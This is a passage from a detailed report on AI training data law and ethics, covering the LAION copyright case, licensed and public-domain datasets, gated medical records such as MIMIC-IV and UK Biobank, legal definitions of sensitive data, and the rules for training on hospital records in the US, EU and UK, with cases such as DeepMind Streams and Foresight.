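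Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION's software had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. LAION's argument seems stronger, because the software repeated the comparison billions of times and most large analyses consist of small steps.

The court has not yet ruled. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reported in late November that the court would announce its decision on 17 December. That may not settle the dispute, because the German law at issue implements an EU directive, and the judges must refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Soon after the hearing, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the court as "poised" to do so. A referral would probably add more than a year, but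 it would produce an EU-wide answer on research exceptions and on what makes an opt-out machine-readable. Meanwhile, the European Commission is considering whether to revise the directive.

### Choosing works by licence or age

A curator can avoid most of these arguments by collecting only works that people may freely reuse. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, court decisions, government documents and transcripts of online videos. The team included only works in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, so it left out works whose licence forbids commercial use.

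The team could not rely on the labels alone, because people sometimes upload other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant. For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons licences, which are standard permissions that authors can attach to their work. It then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept the 537 where it could confirm that the licence covered all the text. A licence notice on a blog may apply to only one photograph, for example, but software could apply it to the whole page. For videos, the team picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own openly licensed material.

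The developers also trained two models with seven billion parameters on the Common Pile. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. This is good evidence that a useful small model does not need unlicensed data, but weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026, which train on far more text than the Common Pile contains.

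Harvard's Institutional Books dataset relies on books being old enough to be out of copyright, rather than on licences. Google began scanning books from Harvard's libraries in 2006 and scanned about 1.08 million volumes. The university's Institutional Data Initiative, which Microsoft and OpenAI help to fund, looked up each volume's copyright status through HathiTrust, a library partnership that keeps a database of copyright decisions. It released the 983,004 volumes it identified as being in the public domain, which contain about 242 billion tokens. A book in the public domain in the United States can still be under copyright in Europe, where protection generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so European developers may need to check the volumes' status again.

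Choosing works by their rights status solves only the copyright problem. Many openly licensed works require credit to the author, and there is no settled way for a chatbot's developer to give it. A licence also does not protect the privacy of the people a work describes. Anyone may reprint an American court's judgment in a divorce case, but the judgment can contain the couple's income, health problems and accusations against each other. Old library books carry less of this risk because most of the people in them are dead.

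### Gated access to hospital records

Some institutions keep control of records that are too sensitive to publish. MIMIC-IV contains the hospital and intensive care records of more than 360,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers get it through PhysioNet, a platform run by a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A researcher has to go through several steps:

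1. Register on the site, state an affiliation, and name a reference, such as a supervisor, whom PhysioNet can contact.
2. Complete an online course on research with human data and upload the certificate.
3. Wait for PhysioNet to review the application and grant "credentialed" status.
4. Sign the data use agreement, a contract that sets out what the researcher may do with the dataset.
5. Download the files or analyse them on a cloud service.

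In the agreement, researchers promise to keep the files secure, to use them only for lawful scientific research, and not to try to identify patients. They must report any identifying details they find. They may not share the data with anyone else, so even close colleagues have to apply separately.

The ban on sharing also covers sending data to commercial AI models. In guidance first published in 2023, PhysioNet told researchers not to paste MIMIC records into ChatGPT or send them through OpenAI's ordinary API, since this gives a third party access. It allowed some cloud services, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, if the researcher opts out of human review of the data. The same model may therefore be allowed through one service but not another. The safest choice is a model that runs on the researcher's own computers.

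PhysioNet also asks researchers to treat a model trained on its restricted data as sensitive, and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. Yet Google lists MIMIC-CXR, a related restricted collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, among the training data of MedGemma, a medical model that anyone who accepts Google's terms can download without going through PhysioNet's checks. This is not evidence of a breach, because a company can agree separate terms with an institution.

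UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and holds their genetic data, body scans and health records. Unlike PhysioNet, it reviews each project as well as the researcher. Applicants must register, describe their proposed study, and show that it is health-related and in the public interest. Their institution then signs an agreement and pays a fee. Companies can apply too. UK Biobank now expects most researchers to work on its own cloud platform, which gives it more control over the data than if the files were on a university's computers. Its agreement bars researchers from passing volunteers' records to outsiders, which would rule out pasting them into a public chatbot.

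### When researchers break the terms

In April 2026 the British government told Parliament that someone had advertised UK Biobank data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank traced the listings to three research institutions that had obtained the data legitimately, and suspended their access. The data did not include names or addresses, and the government believed nobody had bought the data before Alibaba took the listings down. Researchers have also accidentally exposed volunteers' data by uploading data files to GitHub along with their code.

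Other breaches involve using data for a forbidden purpose rather than leaking them. Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor in 2022 after the US National Institutes of Health found that he had used genetic data from its restricted archive for research on race and intelligence that the agency had not approved.

In both cases the institution could identify who had received the data and cut off their access, which Common Crawl and LAION cannot do when downloads are anonymous. But suspending an account does not retrieve files that have already been downloaded, and an institution may learn of a prohibited study only when the researcher publishes it. A company that trained a model on such records would have even less reason than a researcher to reveal it.

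## What makes data sensitive

Almost everyone agrees that hospital records are sensitive, but people disagree about shopping lists and forum posts, and a developer who filters training data needs a test for these. Lawmakers and scholars mainly judge sensitivity by the type of information, who holds it, or how much harm someone could do with it.

### Type, holder and harm

Most privacy laws list types of sensitive data. A developer can compare a dataset with the list before training, without predicting how people will use the model, and a regulator can repeat the check. The lists also reflect how governments and employers have persecuted people over their religion, ethnic origin and union membership. A list spares each person from having to prove that exposure would be dangerous.

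The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this approach a dead end, arguing that the categories are arbitrary and their borders blurry. For example, sleep records from a smartwatch are health data, but California's definition of biometric information also mentions "sleep, health, or exercise data that contain identifying information" (Prighter's copy of the statute).

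Solove's most serious objection is that companies can use ordinary data as a proxy for sensitive data. Unless the law covers proxies, a company can get around the law's list of sensitive data by studying people's shopping instead of their medical files. But if the law does cover them, nearly all personal data are arguably sensitive, and Solove concludes that most organisations are already breaking the law.

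Other laws impose duties on whoever holds the data, such as a hospital or a bank. People have to tell doctors things they would tell nobody else, and a duty of confidentiality makes this safe. The duty can cover the whole file, so nobody has to decide whether a patient's remark about her marriage is as sensitive as her blood test. This protection is weaker once the information moves, because the duty usually stays with the original holder. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee warned that data which seem safe with a doctor can be dangerous in someone else's hands (openparliament.ca).

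Solove proposes protecting data in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring them. An opinion piece in The Hill similarly urges lawmakers to regulate specific harms and benefits instead of how data arise and who collects them. This approach covers cases that lists of sensitive data miss. A home address is rarely on such lists, but it can be the most dangerous fact in a file about a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband.

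However, the company that wants the data is usually the one predicting the harm. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses, and a regulator will struggle to prove an optimistic forecast wrong before anyone gets hurt. It therefore seems sensible to treat a list as the minimum, which an assessment of harm can add to but not shorten.

### What the legal lists contain

Article 9 of the GDPR covers seven groups of data, listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*. California has a longer list of "sensitive personal information", quoted in Revision Legal's *California Adds "Neural Data" to Consumer Privacy Protection Act*. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, covers only health data but defines it broadly.

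| Type of data | GDPR Article 9 | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No, though sexual health is covered |
| Ethnic origin, religion, union membership | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | Yes | No | No |
| Precise location | No | Yes | If it suggests that someone sought health care |
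| Passport and social security numbers | No | Yes | No |
| Bank account and card numbers | No | Only with a code or password that gives access | No |
| Income, debts and spending | No | No | Only spending that reveals health |

Health is on all three lists, while most financial data are on none. The GDPR's ordinary rules apply to a bank statement, and banks have their own duties of secrecy, but Article 9 protects the statement only if it reveals something on that article's list, such as political opinions through a donation to a party. Hong and colleagues found documents in CommonPool that contained passport and credit card numbers. California's list includes the passport numbers, but it includes the credit card numbers only if an access code came with them.

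The lists also have different effects. Article 9 bans processing the data it lists, with exceptions, while Californians can only limit a business's use and disclosure of their sensitive information to certain purposes, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is "Personal Information"?*. This right applies only if the business uses the information to infer things about them, and a developer could say it doesn't do that with most text in a web crawl. In Washington, a company needs consent to collect health data that it doesn't need to provide a service the person asked for, and people can sue over violations.

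Legislators can extend a list of sensitive data when technology changes. The California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) added neural data, meaning measurements of a person's nervous system. This partly answers Solove, since legislators can fix gaps in a list, but only after someone notices them.

### How people rank their own data

Public opinion only partly matches these lists. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 90% of American adults surveyed called their social security number very sensitive, and 55% said the same of their health and medicines. Only about a fifth said so of their religious or political views, and 8% of their buying habits.

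That survey is old, and a majority's view is a poor guide to what a minority needs. Most Americans can mention their religion without fear, but a convert's family might disown him if they found out about his. People may also have rated their buying habits as less sensitive because they didn't think about what a company could infer from them.

Recent surveys measure people's willingness to share data more than they rank data by sensitivity. In *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports on an Ipsos survey for Wolters Kluwer. Patients were less willing to use AI for healthcare if it required their personal data or health information, and about 89% said its answers need human oversight. Fewer than a third of US adults used AI to find a healthcare provider, deal with their health insurance or plan a diet. Vaidya attributes this to a lack of trust, though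 some people may not have needed to do those things. Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to clinicians, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots.

### One diagnosis in four places

Suppose a hospital psychiatrist diagnoses a woman with bipolar disorder and records it in the clinical notes. The woman asks a chatbot about her medication, enters the diagnosis and her moods in a fitness app, and later describes her illness on an open forum under her own name. The protection she gets depends on where the information is and where she lives.

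| Where the diagnosis appears | HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Washington's health data law, if she lives there | GDPR, if she lives in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital note | Applies | Exempt, because HIPAA applies | Article 9 applies |
| Message to a chatbot | Does not apply, unless a covered provider supplies the chatbot | Applies | Article 9 applies |
| Fitness app | Does not apply, unless a covered provider supplies the app | Applies | Article 9 applies |
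| Public forum post | Does not apply | Probably exempt as public information | Article 9 applies, but its exception for data she made public may too |

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The law binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, healthcare providers who bill electronically, and contractors who handle patient records for any of them. If a patient asks a chatbot about her health on her own, the developer is serving her rather than her hospital, so HIPAA does not bind it. If her hospital hires the same developer to run a chatbot for its patients, HIPAA applies to what she types there.

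An exact copy of a medical record can lose HIPAA's protection. If a patient downloads a psychiatrist's note and pastes it into her own chatbot account, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not the chatbot developer's. *Health data privacy with AI starts before you press send* (Neely, 2026) therefore advises people to work out where their information will go before they share it.

Other US laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. It also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users if the app has disclosed their data without permission. In 2023 GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescriptions, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others without telling the users. In California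 the chatbot message would count as sensitive personal information and carry the limited right that comes with that status.

The forum post has the least protection in the US, because California's exemption for publicly available information probably covers it and Washington has a similar exclusion. The EU has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that this requires an explicit choice to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. If a site offers privacy settings, the user must have understood them when choosing. If it offers none, the site must have told her beforehand who would see the post, and she must have explicitly agreed. A post in a members-only support group would therefore not qualify.

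Going public about an illness also doesn't give others permission to use all other data connected with it. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Facebook showed him advertisements related to it, using data about his activity on other websites. In 2024 the EU court ruled that his remark did not allow Facebook to use the other data in this way, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter. By the same reasoning, the woman's forum post would not allow a company to use her pharmacy orders.

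Protection by content is better for her, because she could lose a job over the diagnosis wherever an employer finds it. But this protection is much harder for developers to provide, because a company with billions of web pages has to find the health information among them, whereas a hospital already knows that it holds medical records.

### Illness and debt inferred from ordinary data

A record can reveal an illness or a debt without naming it. If a phone is at a cancer centre every third Tuesday, its owner is probably a patient or works there. Regular payments to a short-term lender, followed by overdraft fees, suggest debt.

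The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered this kind of inference in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

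The judges held that data that indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation are sensitive under Article 9 of the GDPR, and the same reasoning applies to illness. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which could mean that the second group requires a more direct link. The judges rejected that distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would weaken the protection the law is meant to give.

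A year later, in the Meta case, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this approach to browsing. Meta had collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their Facebook accounts. The judges said that a visit alone can sometimes reveal sensitive information, even if the user types nothing. It does not matter whether the inference is correct or whether the company meant to make it. If a man reads about HIV for a school project and a company's records suggest that he has it, Article 9 can still apply.

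Neither ruling settled how strong an inference has to be. A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, while a single visit to a page about diabetes is very weak evidence of the visitor's health. In October 2024, in a case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, the court held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. A reasonable probability can therefore be enough. This brings EU law closer to the outcome Solove warns about, in which nearly all data counts as sensitive.

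Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to a list of data types that includes health data but not financial data. If a company works out from a customer's card payments that she has depression and can't pay her rent, only the information about her depression gets that protection. A landlord or an employer could hold either against her, so in this case the list doesn't reflect the potential for harm.

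### What a keyword filter misses

Suppose a developer tries to remove health data by deleting every page that contains words such as "cancer" or "insulin". The filter deletes encyclopedia articles and hospital advice, which reveal nothing about any individual, but keeps a blog post in which a named man complains about losing his hair and spending another Tuesday on a drip, which suggests he is having chemotherapy.

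Such filters can also remove text about the people they are supposed to protect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a collection whose makers had deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist mainly targeted obscene content, but it disproportionately removed pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. A model trained on text with no pages about HIV would probably give worse answers to people who have it.

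A keyword filter gives a developer little legal protection in the EU. The developer can't argue that it wasn't looking for health data, because its aim is irrelevant under Article 9 of the GDPR. On the strict reading of the Meta ruling, a single sensitive item that the filter misses brings the whole dataset under the ban on processing such data, though the proposed Digital Omnibus would soften this.

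A developer can do better by leaving out whole sources, such as patient forums, and by using a language model to check each remaining document in context, as the Olmo team did with its PDFs. A language model would probably recognize what the man on the drip is describing. Removing his name would also help if nothing else in the post identifies him.

Checking documents one at a time cannot catch an inference that depends on several of them. One page may name a woman as the treasurer of her running club, and another may mention that the club's treasurer has missed the season for treatment. The judges in the Lithuanian case similarly warned that combining published details can produce a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

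A trained model can itself infer personal details from what people write. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for details such as their location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, gave away the city. Current models are probably better at this. A developer who has filtered the training data carefully therefore still needs to test what the model will guess about people, and limit its answers where necessary.

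## Who may authorise training on medical records

A hospital needs permission to train a model on its patients' health data, and the law often lets someone other than the patient give that permission. The hospital already knows which of its files contain health data, so it does not need the filters that developers rely on when they train on web data.

### Permissions under US law

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has no separate rules for AI. If a hospital wants a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will need intensive care, its lawyers have to fit the project into one of several permissions that mostly date from the early 2000s.

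A patient can give written permission, which HIPAA calls an authorisation, for their medical records to be used in training. The form has to describe the records, name who will disclose and receive them, and state the purpose and when the permission expires. The hospital generally can't refuse to treat someone who won't sign. A patient can revoke the authorisation later, but the hospital does not have to undo what it has already done in reliance on it, which probably includes training a model.

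Without signed authorisation from patients, a hospital may still be able to train a model on their records as part of its own operations. HIPAA lets it use records to assess and improve the quality of its care, which would probably cover a pneumonia model for its own wards. It would not cover a model whose main aim was to produce generalisable knowledge, because HIPAA treats that as research. A hospital that starts an improvement project and later decides to sell the model has to find a new permission.

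Hospitals often hire a company to build such models. A company that handles patient records for a hospital is its business associate, and a contract between them, which patients don't normally see, sets out what the company may do. In general, it may do only what the hospital could do. It can train the pneumonia model for the hospital, and it can combine records from several client hospitals if the analysis serves their operations. It can't simply use the same records to improve a product that it sells to everyone else. HIPAA makes an exception for the company's own "proper management and administration". The company could argue that this includes product development, but the phrase fits bookkeeping and server security much better. A contract clause that lets the company de-identify the records and keep the result would be safer for it.

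For research without authorisation, the hospital needs a waiver from an institutional review board (a committee that checks the ethics of research on people) or from a similar privacy board. The board must find that the study meets three criteria:

1. The use of the records poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy. The researchers need a plan to protect identifying details, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and a written promise not to reuse the records or pass them on, with narrow exceptions.
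2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. They could not practicably do it without access to the identifiable records.

The Common Rule is a separate regulation for federally funded research. Under it, a waiver must also not harm patients' rights or welfare, and researchers should give patients relevant information afterwards where appropriate. But the rule exempts many studies of existing records that HIPAA already covers.

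The board has wide discretion in interpreting "practicably". A team can't easily contact 200,000 former patients, some of whom have died, but it could seek consent from 300 people who still come to the clinic every month. The first criterion fits AI poorly because destroying the identifying details in a dataset does not remove anything the model has memorised. A board that reviews a training project should therefore ask about the model as well.

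Some projects can use a limited data set, from which the hospital has removed names, street addresses, medical record numbers and other direct identifiers. Dates and postcodes can stay, which matters for a model that learns how an illness develops. The recipient signs a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact the patients. Limited data sets are available only for research, public health and health care operations.

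Finally, the hospital can de-identify the records by one of two methods that HIPAA recognises. HIPAA then no longer applies to them, so the hospital can give or sell them to an AI company. It would need the patients' authorisation to sell identifiable records.

| Permission | Who decides | Whether the patient is told |
|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | The patient | Yes, on the form |
| The hospital's own operations | The hospital | In general terms, in its privacy notice |
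| Work by a business associate | The hospital and the vendor, by contract | In general terms, in the same notice |
| Research with a waiver | A review board, and then the hospital | Seldom, but the patient can ask for a list of disclosures to outsiders |
| Limited data set | The hospital, through a data use agreement | No |
| De-identified data | The hospital, or the vendor if its contract allows | No |

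The hospital's lawyers will often start at the bottom of this table, because a project that works with de-identified data needs the fewest approvals.

### The GDPR and the European Health Data Space

In the EU, a hospital that trains a model on patient records needs both an ordinary legal ground and an exception to the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing health data. One exception is the patients' explicit consent. Another is for providing and managing health care, which might cover a model for the hospital's own wards. A third is for scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

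National laws differ. Ireland generally requires explicit consent for health research, unless a national committee finds that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the need for consent. Germany has let hospitals use their own patients' data for research without consent since 2024. Privately funded work can also count as research, but this is harder to argue for a company that is only fine-tuning a product for sale. A hospital has to tell patients about any new purpose for their records, but a university or company that gets the records from the hospital can publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

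The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create a common procedure for what it calls secondary use, meaning any use beyond the patient's own care. It names the training of algorithms and AI systems as a permitted purpose, within health research. An application will go through these steps:

1. A company, university or public body applies to a national health data access body and describes the data it wants and why.
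2. The access body checks the purpose. It must refuse uses such as setting insurance premiums, making decisions about job offers and advertising.
3. It normally decides within three months, and can issue a data permit for up to ten years.
4. Hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The applicant gets anonymised data unless it shows that it needs pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names.
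5. The applicant works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it can take only non-personal results.

A model that has memorised parts of the records may contain personal data, in which case developers could not take it out of the secure environment. The regulation doesn't specify how an access body should check a model for personal data.

Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out won't affect permits that an access body has already issued, and member states can override it for some important public purposes. Access bodies must publish information about the permits but don't have to write to each patient.

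These rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and for some types of data, including genetic data, from March 2031. They will move much of the power over records from hospitals to the access bodies, because European hospitals will have to comply with a valid permit, whereas an American hospital can refuse any company that asks for its data.

### Confidentiality in the UK

British doctors owe their patients a duty of confidentiality under the common law, which judges have developed case by case. A project that trains AI on medical records has to satisfy both this duty and the UK's version of the GDPR. When a general practitioner refers a patient to a hospital, the doctors can assume that the patient agrees to share the relevant records, but they can't assume that the patient agrees to AI training on them.

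Researchers who want confidential records usually need explicit consent or "section 251 support". Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the duty of confidentiality to be set aside for medical purposes. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications, with advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group. Applicants must show that asking for consent is not practicable and that anonymised data would not be enough. An ethics committee reviews the study separately. Patients can register a national data opt-out, which normally keeps their confidential records out of projects that rely on section 251 but doesn't cover anonymised data.

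NHS England, which runs the health service in England, takes advice from an Advisory Group for Data on the national datasets it holds. According to its minutes for 5 June 2025 (NHS England, 2025), the group declined to support a study of death rates among former professional footballers as it stood, and suggested that no data should be transferred until the players had received a leaflet and had a chance to opt out.

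GP practices are legally responsible for their own patients' records, which gives them some power to block sharing. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, encouraged practices to stop sending patient data to outside organisations as part of a contract dispute (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). Such a dispute may keep a patient's data out of a study, whatever the patient would have wanted.

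### When software for patient care needs more data

Hospitals can share records fairly freely for a patient's own treatment, which gives them a reason to describe a project as care. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented to this sharing as part of their own care. But most of them had no kidney injury, and the trust had shared the records to test the app's safety before doctors used it.

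The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in 2017 that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. The trust accepted the findings, and Verdict reports that DeepMind apologised for underestimating the NHS's rules on patient data. The ICO imposed no fine. A man later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances varied too much for a single claim.

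Streams applied a fixed NHS formula rather than a trained model, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI training. But if testing a kidney app was too remote from most patients' care, training a general medical model on their records would be even more remote.

A lawsuit in Ohio raises a similar issue about recordings. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports that a mother, suing as Jane Doe, accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of recording her children's appointments without meaningful informed consent. The hospital uses Abridge, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products.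 Some of the children's visits were for mental health care.

It is unclear how widely the hospital used Abridge. The complaint alleges that all its clinics had adopted it by May 2025, but local media reported around that time that roughly a quarter of its clinicians used such tools. The hospital says it strongly disputes the claims and describes its technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

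Even if the hospital is right about HIPAA, that would not fully answer the complaint. Abridge could transcribe a visit as the hospital's business associate without telling the mother. If the contract, which the family never saw, let Abridge de-identify the recordings, it could also use them for its own products without telling her. The hospital's position would be much weaker if Abridge trained on identifiable recordings for its own benefit.

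State law may also require consent to the recording itself. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes another class action, which claims that healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Pennsylvania generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, while Ohio usually requires only one participant's agreement.

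### Foresight and the Covid exception

In England, a dispute about purpose stopped one of the largest medical AI projects so far. During the pandemic, the NHS collected GP records from almost the whole population for work on Covid-19. Researchers at two London universities later used these records, linked with hospital and vaccination data, to train Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records had codes in place of names. The records and the model stayed in NHS England's secure environment, and the companies that supplied the computing power could not see either.

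The researchers relied on a data sharing agreement between the NHS and a group of universities for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. In *Medical Records*, a health minister's answer to a question in Parliament, Merron (2025) explains that the agreement let the universities approve individual projects, subject to an oversight committee with an NHS representative. Independent advisers reviewed the agreement eight times between 2020 and 2022 but did not review the projects under it.

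Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that an AI model, Foresight, was being trained on data collected for Covid research. RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it.

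The campaign group medConfidential made a fuller case against the project in its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It alleges that the organisers turned an exception for Covid into an exception for everything. The collection had left out people who had told their GP to keep their records in the practice, but because of the emergency, NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic work, but if Foresight was not pandemic work, the reason for ignoring the objections of patients who had opted out nationally no longer applies. The group also disputes that the NHS had "stripped away" personal information, since the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her.

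The original permission may cover the first version of Foresight, but it is hard to see how it could cover the broader version its developers wanted. The project's official title referred to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and a model of that period could help the NHS plan for the pandemic's after-effects. But the press release also promised predictions of heart attacks and new diagnoses, and the developers hoped to expand beyond Covid research.

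NHS England stopped new projects under the agreement and sent those awaiting approval to its Advisory Group for Data. medConfidential reports that the group did not support most of them. In October 2025 the group considered revised proposals and asked, among other things, whether they counted as "COVID-19 research" (NHS England, 2025). The public has learned little about the review of Foresight itself. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone asked for it (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025), and NHS England's web page about the project, last edited in July 2025, describes the work as paused.

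The government has looked for a broader legal basis. In November 2025 it was planning to let researchers use the pandemic data for studies unrelated to Covid, despite doctors' concerns, according to Mediformatica. The planned direction is titled "GP Data for Consented Research", which suggests that it is for studies whose participants have agreed to take part. That would avoid the main objection to Foresight but would not supply a dataset of 57 million people.

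### De-identified records and commercial partners

Patients have had less success against companies that use records without names. Google worked with the University of Chicago's hospital to build models that predict outcomes such as death and readmission. The published study covered 114,003 patients at two hospitals, and ethics boards approved it without requiring patients' consent. The Chicago records had no names, but they included dates of treatment and free-text notes.

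Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining dates in the records with what it knew about their movements, for instance from their phones. The university had also received a licence to use the resulting models, which he said made the transfer a sale that needed his authorisation. HIPAA doesn't let patients sue for violations, so he relied on contract and privacy claims. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020. In 2023 an appeals court held that he lacked standing to sue, because he had not plausibly alleged that Google had identified anyone or that he had suffered a concrete harm. The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the transfer was lawful.

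Australia's largest radiology chain, I-MED, formed a joint venture in 2019 with the start-up Harrison.ai, which used about 30 million patient scans and their reports to train a diagnostic tool. CHOICE's *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy* reports that the tool is approved in more than 40 countries and that there is no evidence the patients gave informed consent, which neither company disputes. In July 2025 the Australian privacy regulator found no breach because I-MED had de-identified the data, so they were no longer personal information.

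The regulator added that its finding depended on the strict controls around the data, and that the same records might not count as de-identified if they were made public. Under this finding, a patient's consent is legally irrelevant once the records are de-identified well enough, even if the purpose is commercial and the patient would have objected. In Britain, by contrast, records with codes in place of names remain personal data if someone can still link them to people, so the regulator there can also examine the purpose.

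### Researchers who skip the permission

Some breaches raise no dispute about what counts as consent. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, disclosed on 5 November 2026 that people had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission and against the school's policies. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that the data came from two imaging sites and included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, but no names or addresses. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted, and said it had found no sign of misuse.

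This isn't a limited data set even without names, because HIPAA also requires the removal of medical record numbers. A review board might still have granted the researchers a waiver if they had asked for one. It is unclear whether any tool's developer trained on what the researchers entered. If one did, deleting the uploaded files would not be enough to undo the training.

A review board's approval of a study does not cover every tool its staff might use. In May 2026, someone working on an approved study at a Californian hospital system accidentally uploaded a file with patients' dates of birth and record numbers to an outside AI platform (Loma Linda University Health, 2026). The hospital asked the platform to delete the file. Review boards could prevent some of these mistakes by asking researchers to name the AI services they plan to use.

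### Selective consent and what patients accept

The best argument for training without individual consent is that patients who agree differ from those who don't. A Canadian stroke registry, which Jack Tu and colleagues described in 2004, sought consent from every patient but obtained it from only 39% in its first phase and 51% in its second. In the second phase, 6.9% of the enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others, probably because the sickest patients could not answer a request for consent. The overall death rate was about 14%, twice the rate among enrolled patients, so a model trained only on enrolled patients would badly underestimate how dangerous a stroke is.

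In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records and found that people who agreed often differed from those who did not in age, sex, income or health. The direction of the differences varied from study to study, so a developer can't apply a standard correction. A hospital that knows basic facts about all its patients can give more weight to under-represented groups, but this works only if the patients who agreed resemble the rest of their group.

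The way researchers ask for consent also affects who takes part. In a 2005 trial, Cornelia Junghans and colleagues randomly assigned 510 British patients with angina to an opt-in or an opt-out approach. They recruited 38% of the opt-in group and 50% of the opt-out group, and those who opted in were healthier than those recruited through the opt-out. The patients had to attend a clinic, so the result may not apply exactly to records, where taking part requires no effort. But it suggests that an opt-out keeps more of the sick patients, whose records matter most for training a medical model.

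Complete data can also help patients whom smaller datasets miss. The British Heart Foundation, whose data centre arranged access for the Foresight team, argued that the diversity of the training data could help reveal and address inequalities in healthcare. Someone with a rare disease has a strong interest in other people's records being available. This supports using nearly everyone's data, but it doesn't show that a company should own the result or that the NHS should keep the project quiet.

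Secrecy can make the data less complete. In 2021 the British government announced a plan to collect GP records for research and planning, with little publicity and only a few weeks to object. More than a million people registered a national opt-out in about a month, and the government shelved the plan. About one in twenty patients in England has opted out. Some patients may also tell their doctor less, which would harm their care as well as the data, though how often this happens is hard to measure.

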